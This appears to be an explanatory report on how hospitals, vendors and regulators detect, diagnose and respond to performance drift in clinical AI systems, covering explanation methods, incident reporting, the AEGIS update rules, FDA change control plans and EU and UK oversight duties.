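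In a separate analysis, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They had added a hospital tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use it. The researchers then compared heat maps from this model and a normal one on images without the tag. For three of the four heat-map methods, the two models' maps had an average similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. The maps therefore contained traces of the shortcut, but a hospital has only the flawed model's maps and cannot make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, likewise finds that explanations contain significant information about unknown shortcuts, but that people often cannot see it.

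Heat maps can also raise false alarms. When an X-ray had the tag, the maps partly highlighted it even for the normal model, which did not use the tag. A doctor who saw this might blame the tag and stop looking for the real fault. *Feature salience* (2026), which used watermarks and changes in lightness, argues that explanations reflect what stands out in an image more than what is informative for the task.

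### When physicians did name the cues

Physicians did better when researchers showed them how an image would have to change for the model to change its output. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues) examined five melanoma classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generative model produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The researchers trained the generative model to alter only features that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

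Two dermatologists independently examined these pairs, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words. The study covered thousands of images. In most pairs the dermatologists noticed darker pigmentation of the lesion, which doctors also treat as a warning sign. But they also noticed hair, brown spots and a pink tint on the surrounding skin.

The researchers tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colors of 20,260 images. As the dermatologists' notes had suggested, making an image pinker moved one classifier's prediction toward benign and another's toward malignant. Different lighting or camera settings could therefore change the predictions. Heat maps would probably not have revealed this cue, because a tint covers the whole image.

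The dermatologists could name a cue without being able to tell what caused it. They often saw darker surrounding skin in the malignant version, which could reflect lighting, camera settings or the patient's skin tone. The altered images did not show which of these was responsible, although a hospital would need a different remedy for each. The method also requires access to the model, which the developers of several other systems declined to provide.

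In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a similar method for eight tasks, but their generative model changed one feature at a time. Clinical specialists described each feature, and then a panel that also included engineers and social scientists discussed why it might help the model. Eye makeup was associated with predictions of low hemoglobin, perhaps because women are more likely both to wear makeup and to have low hemoglobin. In chest X-rays, underexposure was associated with predictions of an abnormality. Lang and colleagues think clinical or technical experts alone would probably have missed some of these associations.

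A clinician can also suspect a shortcut without seeing altered images. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician pointed out that a model for collapsed lungs might be relying on chest drains and asked an AI coding agent to reduce this dependence. The new model had a higher AUROC for patients without drains in every dataset. Researchers already knew about this shortcut, so the study does not show how often clinicians would think of a new one. The result fits the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, because an explanation or a test is much more useful once someone has a specific suspicion.

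None of these studies gave clinicians a system that had begun to fail in use and asked them why. The studies by DeGrave and colleagues and by Lang and colleagues came closest, but they asked which cues a model relied on. A model may begin to fail while still relying on the same cues, because the camera, the patients or the way staff work has changed.

### Knowledge and training

Clinicians might be better at identifying the cause if they knew more about AI, but it is hard to say how much they know now. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) writes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that no validated test of such knowledge exists. The most common questionnaire on digital health skills dates from 2006 and asks people to rate their own competence, which they consistently overestimate. Studies of health professionals mostly measure their willingness to use AI and seldom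 test skills such as interpreting an external validation or checking whether a model works equally well for different groups.

Her paper is a narrative review whose literature search ended in April 2025, so it may have missed newer tests. She also acknowledges that some existing tests may cover part of what is missing. Her main claim, that poor understanding has contributed to well-known AI failures, is a hypothesis. One of her examples is a sepsis algorithm that performed poorly at standard alert thresholds, but better-informed doctors could not have fixed it.

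The evidence on training is also indirect. The Pakistani physicians whose accuracy fell when ChatGPT's answers contained inserted errors had all taken a course on evaluating AI critically. Such training evidently does not prevent the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helps. The course taught physicians to judge individual answers, and someone who does this well may still not know why a sepsis score has drifted.

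Researchers could test whether clinicians can identify the cause of a failure by describing past failures with known causes, such as a change of units, a new scanner or a fall in prevalence, and giving clinicians only the information they would normally have. With five causes to choose from, guessing would be right 20% of the time. If 100 clinicians judged one failure each, a score above about 28% would be statistically better than chance. Giving some of them a model card or a log of recent hospital changes would show whether better information helps more than training does.

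### What an incident report can record

Clinicians who notice something odd can file an incident report. These reports usually describe a single event that harmed or could have harmed a patient, whereas drift is a change in how often something happens. The nurses in Michigan had too many alerts, but no single alert would have been much of an incident.

A rise in staff reports does not reliably show that a model is missing more cases. Suppose a model misses 50 cases a month and staff report 4% of them, or two a month. If the misses double, the hospital can expect four reports a month, but it would get four or more in about one month in seven even if nothing had changed. The expected number of reports would also double if a training session made staff twice as likely to report a miss.

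A report is more useful if the form records enough detail for the hospital to find the prediction in its log. The hospital also needs the log to count the total number of predictions, since the reports alone don't provide it. The form could also ask what has recently changed on the ward, because a clinician may otherwise leave out a new order set that seems unrelated to the model.

Some vendors collect feedback inside the tool. Abridge, which makes software that writes clinical notes, told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). An edit or a low rating shows that something was wrong with a note, but only the comments could explain why. HTI-5 keeps a requirement for user feedback on "evidence-based" tools, which the rule treats as a separate category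 from predictive ones.

Finlayson and colleagues want reporting to be easy and the committee to tell clinicians what it did about each concern. A nurse who gets no answer after reporting strange scores is unlikely to keep reporting them.

### Local knowledge and responsibility

The strongest argument for involving clinicians is that they know some facts that the IT department never learns, such as the earlier donepezil prescriptions. Automated monitoring might eventually detect the effect, but a remark from a doctor could save weeks of analysis.

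The objection is that a hospital that asks clinicians for such facts may come to expect a diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight of individual outputs as they appear from oversight of the whole system over time. In its framework, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, while a system designer watches for drift across many cases. Each needs different information and powers. The paper warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A doctor who sees only the score and cannot inspect the inputs or change the model would be in this position.

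Both sides could accept a division of labor in which the hospital asks clinicians what has changed on their ward since a certain date and the technical team tests whether those changes explain the failure. This requires a technical team, but 78% of office-based physicians also use certified record software, according to HHS, and a small practice is unlikely to have anyone who can trace a data feed. Its doctors may have to rely on the vendor to find the cause, even when the vendor's own update may have caused the failure.

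## Responding to a failure and deciding who is responsible

A hospital often has to act before anyone has found the cause of a failure. If a data feed has broken, someone has to repair it, because a model adjusted to fit the faulty data will fail again once the data are corrected. For other failures, the hospital and the vendor have six main responses, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Failure it suits | How it can backfire |
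|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A suspected problem that nobody has confirmed | Staff ignore the warning, or start rejecting correct outputs |
| Change the alert threshold | Scores that are all too high or too low, in roughly the right order | False alerts fall, but missed cases rise |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks that are wrong by about the same factor for everyone | Staff stop treating patients whom treatment was protecting |
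| Retrain | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | The new version does worse on patients the old one handled well |
| Restrict to some patients | A failure confined to one scanner, site or group | The excluded patients lose the benefit |
| Suspend | An obvious malfunction or confirmed serious harm | Staff lose a tool that was still helping most patients |

A warning is quick to issue and easy to withdraw, but Vicente and Matute found that a general warning about AI errors reduced mistakes in one experiment and made no significant difference in the next. If a warning specifies which patients are affected, such as those scanned on a new machine, users at least know which cases to check.

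Changing the threshold suits cases like the mammography software update that tripled recall rates. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold for the new software version. This works only if the model still ranks patients well. Suppose the scores of patients with and without a condition follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, specificity falls to 78%, and raising the threshold by the same amount restores both figures. If the update instead adds noise that widens both curves by half, specificity falls to 80% and sensitivity to 71%. Raising the threshold can return specificity to 90%, but sensitivity then drops to 55%. Before the threshold is changed, 22% of patients without the condition get false alerts in the first case and 20% in the second,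 so someone who looked only at false alerts could hardly tell the two apart.

Recalibration can undo the benefit of a model's alerts. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of an event, and staff who act on the alerts prevent half of the 20 expected events. The records show ten events, so a recalibrated model gives these patients a risk of 10%. If staff treat only patients above 15%, they will stop treating this group, and the expected number of events will return to 20.

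Retraining can repair a model that no longer ranks patients correctly, but it needs recent outcomes, which treatment may have altered. In the Toronto hospitals, longer training on new data also made the model lose patterns it had learned from older data.

Excluding some patients from a model's use preserves its benefit for the rest. The restriction works best when the software enforces it, because staff can easily forget a memo. If the excluded patients belong to a legally protected group, the restriction may be unfair to them.

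Suspending a model has drawbacks even when the model is flawed. A breast screening clinic that saw 2,000 women a month would find about three fewer cancers a month if it suspended its AI, assuming the detection rates of the Swedish MASAI trial. It would also have to go back to having two radiologists read every exam.

Rotalinti and colleagues match the response to the speed and size of the drift. A sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify immediate suspension and a report to the authorities. For a small, gradual drift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The speed of the drift matters because accuracy keeps falling while a repair is prepared. Over three months of preparation, accuracy would drop another 0.4 percentage points if it were falling by 1.5 points a year, as AAPHelp's did in Scotland, but 15 points if it were falling by five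 points a month.

### AEGIS and its four decisions

A repaired model can be worse than the one it replaces, so someone has to test it and decide whether to release it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed rules for this decision. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that the Karolinska Institutet study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on October 13, 2026, but the details below come from the March 2026 preprint.

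AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of patients that developers never use for training. It then checks the following rules in order and stops at the first that applies. The thresholds come from a trial run on sepsis, and the researchers stress that they are only illustrative.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version |
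| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

AEGIS also uses data from newly arrived patients to test the version already in use. It raises a separate alarm if that version's sensitivity is below the floor or clearly lower than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. The alarm can accompany any of the four decisions. If it accompanies the approval of a new version, the hospital has a reason to switch quickly. If it accompanies a rejection, the hospital has no safe version to use, which Afdideh and colleagues consider the most critical state.

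Because of a gap in its rules, AEGIS can approve the new version without comment when between 70% and 90% of the inputs have shifted. A shift of that size is too large for conditional approval but too small to set off the alarm by itself.

For the sepsis test, the researchers used records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and reserved 4,067 for the fixed test set. The first six versions, trained on growing amounts of ordinary data, all passed. The researchers then created problems to trigger the other decisions.

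| Version | What the researchers added to the training data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (first version) | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approve |
| 6 | A batch with half its patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with wildly distorted values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
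| 9 | Ordinary patients | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted labels and values | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

Version 8 should have gone to clinical review. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, a larger drop than the one that led to version 7's review. Both drops involve few patients, however. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training set (8.8%), version 7's drop amounts to seven or eight patients.

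Such rules can miss a large decline from one version to the next. AEGIS approved version 9 because its specificity was still far above 0.60, even though it had fallen by ten points from version 8 and false alerts had more than tripled as a result. At the same rate of sepsis, the share of alerts that were correct would have dropped from about 60% to 36%, and staff would certainly have noticed.

The second test involved outlining brain tumors on MRI scans. Afdideh and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match, and set a minimum of 0.676. They first trained the model on scans taken after treatment. AEGIS rejected the first two versions and approved the next five, the last of which scored 0.742. By then they had begun adding scans from before surgery. Overlap on those scans rose from 0.836 to 0.931, but on the fixed test set, which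 contained only scans from after treatment, it fell to 0.698. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they scored below the best approved one, although all five exceeded the minimum.

That is the right decision for a hospital that mainly scans treated patients. The same decision would have denied a better model to a hospital that had switched to scanning patients before surgery, so even a fixed test set needs revision when the patients change.

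One of the alarms in this test was almost certainly noise. Overlap on new scans fell from 0.748 to 0.745 between two batches of about 200 patients, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.03. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for small samples, which would have prevented this alarm.

In the sepsis test, the rules produced every decision, but the researchers designed the problems to trigger those decisions. They did not test AEGIS in a working hospital or measure how much staff time it needs.

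### Updates that the FDA authorizes in advance

Manufacturers usually lock an AI device before they sell it, so it does not learn from new patients. In the past, a significant update could require a new application to the FDA, which gave manufacturers a reason to leave a model unchanged even as its performance declined. A predetermined change control plan partly removes this obstacle. The manufacturer describes future updates in its original application and, once the FDA has authorized the plan, can make them without applying again. The FDA first discussed these plans in 2019 and published guidance in August 2025, according to Afdideh and colleagues.

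A plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Rotalinti and colleagues add that the plan should say how to reverse an update that makes performance worse. The maker of a mammography AI could, for example, plan to reset the alert threshold whenever the X-ray equipment gets new software. The protocol would state how many exams the maker will test, how far sensitivity may fall, and when the maker will return to the old threshold.

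The approach works for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but hardly any manufacturer would have written a plan for COVID-19 in 2019. Afdideh and colleagues criticize both the FDA and the EU for not specifying which measure should trigger an update or how large a decline is acceptable. Most public summaries of recent devices do not report a plan, so few buyers can count on one.

An authorized update may make a system better on average but worse on a particular hospital's scanner. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals settle update policies when they buy a system and keep the ability to suspend it or go back to the previous version. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the contract has to guarantee that ability, because the hospital has no copy of the old version.

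### Who monitors in practice

Hospitals often check AI before they introduce it. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes a report by UPMC's Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research, based on interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organizations that used AI from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated platform for such tests. The leaders also meant different things by "validation". Some tracked accuracy and drift over time, while others checked only that the tool fitted into the workflow. With 27 interviews, the percentages could easily be off by 10 to 20 points.

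Checks seem to be much rarer after launch. In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), 75% of survey respondents reported no routine monitoring for drift or performance. The figure is weak evidence because it comes from a press release from a market research firm and an AI consultancy that also promotes a 90-day program to fix the problem.

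*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. The finding does not quite support this, because a hospital may have a procedure that its study did not report. But if each project with a procedure had an 80% chance of reporting it, finding no reports in 12 studies would be very unlikely unless most of the projects had no procedure.

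Existing guidance is of little help to hospitals. Evans (2026) finds that frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software have limitations in how they cover the role of health professionals. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline, which gave little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

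Clinicians often don't know what their employer expects of them either. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey of 355 US physicians and nurses, 27% said their organization had published a policy on generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Of those, 22% (about 6% of all respondents) knew of a policy that divided responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools.

The work also takes time. Black Book Research reports that 59% of frequent users spend at least 30 minutes a day supervising or correcting AI outputs, and that 82% say their employer does not track or recognize this time. Half an hour a day is 110 hours over 220 working days, or nearly three working weeks. Most of this time goes into individual outputs and would not reveal drift unless someone recorded the corrections. Measuring accuracy takes more time, because detecting a doubled miss rate requires labeling a random sample of about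 2,300 patients. At five minutes per chart, this would take one reviewer about 190 hours.

### Authority to override, suspend and restore

On November 18, 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, announced a contract with the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI has also extended its reporting network for device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports.

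Schabacker told hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to act. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: whether to override an output immediately, whether to suspend the tool across a unit, and when it is safe to use again. The clinician with the patient has to be able to override an output. Staff also need to be able to reach someone at night who can suspend the tool, because a committee that meets monthly would be too slow for a fault like the kidney model's.

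Restoring a tool should take longer, because early results after a repair can mislead. A model that still misses 20% of cases has an 11% chance of catching ten in a row. Running the repaired version silently lets the hospital collect more cases without putting patients at risk. The person who decides whether to restore the tool should have no stake in the decision. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which describes hospital reviews of AI failures, proposes that the review authority be independent of the hospital's AI developers and its dealings with vendors. Each review would end with a corrective action, a named person responsible for it and a plan for follow-up. The reviews are based on the meetings at which doctors discuss deaths and complications. US law can protect some of the material those meetings produce, which may encourage staff to speak openly.

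Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at every result protects a hospital much. A quick glance at an X-ray satisfies the requirement, but the hospital learns nothing about how often reviewers catch serious errors unless it audits them.

### Duties in the EU and the UK

Manufacturers in the EU already have to monitor medical devices after sale and report serious incidents under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that is likely to include most medical devices that use AI. Article 72 requires manufacturers to monitor these systems, as Newsbeast notes. Article 26 applies to the organizations that use them, such as hospitals. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) lists what they must do:

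- follow the manufacturer's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor how the system works
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- inform the manufacturer and the authorities immediately of a serious incident.

The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's current guidance as reported by IntuitionLabs. Older accounts, including one by Rotalinti and colleagues, give August 2027.

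Six months of logs is not enough for much of the work this requires. A hospital that kept only the minimum could not compare one winter with the next. The Michigan researchers reran a full year of hospital stays to trace errors in their infection model to the live data feed.

The UK is also moving oversight from approval toward actual use. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that a national commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, including wider use of change control plans, and that the government has accepted all of them. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* adds that the commission wants continuous monitoring, the power to withdraw approval from products that stop working, and penalties for developers. The government promises a draft implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027, according to *Reino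 Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).

### Vendor, hospital, registry or regulator

No single party has both the power to make others act and access to the model, the outcomes and enough patients. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. These distinctions are useful because the party best placed to notice a failure may not be the one liable for the harm.

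The vendor is the obvious choice to take responsibility, since it built the model and is usually the only one that can repair it. It can also see when several customers report the same fault. Rotalinti and colleagues say that emerging guidance gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring drift. But a vendor rarely has the outcomes of a hospital's patients, does not know when the laboratory has changed its test, and has a commercial reason to play down bad results. Some products are also not covered by the duties that apply to medical devices. Cognizant points out that the Epic Sepsis Model had no FDA clearance, so only the hospitals that used it were responsible for overseeing it.

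A hospital has the outcome data and local knowledge, and it can switch the system off immediately, but its capacity is limited. Eleven of the 27 leaders in the UPMC and KLAS interviews named a lack of money, staff, time or other resources as a main obstacle to their AI plans. The Digital Medicine Society says that some large health systems have built dedicated teams, while smaller ones often have to manage on their own. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that even within a large hospital, responsibility for monitoring can be divided among so many departments that feedback never reaches anyone able to change the system.

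A shared registry would help small hospitals, which have too few cases to detect failures quickly on their own. In the earlier CUSUM example, a hospital with five confirmed cases a week took about nine weeks to detect a doubled miss rate. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, they would take only a few days to detect a faulty update that affected all of them. But if the miss rate doubled at only one hospital, the pooled rate would rise from 10% to just 10.5%, so the registry would also have to chart each hospital separately. It would need common definitions too, and the Digital Medicine Society complains that every vendor's dashboard is different. Existing databases are a poor basis for such a registry. Newsbeast describes a study of medical software in the EU's device database that identified 386 products with AI, of which only 28 could be recognized as AI from the database alone.

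Regulators can compel a manufacturer to act and do not profit from sales, but they generally require others to monitor devices rather than do it themselves. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after it reaches the market, but Coleman (2025) reports in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such studies much. The FDA's adverse event database was also not built to detect drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. According to Afdideh and colleagues, it found that hospitals and manufacturers cannot report a gradual loss of accuracy to the database, because such a loss does not count as an adverse event.

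Coleman would focus closer surveillance on devices whose outputs have raised objective concerns about consistency. This would save money, but someone has to measure a device's performance before such a concern can arise. The regulator could make that easier by requiring vendors to disclose every update and to let hospitals export the device's predictions. Hospitals would still have to supply the outcomes, and small ones would need a registry or another outside service to analyze them.
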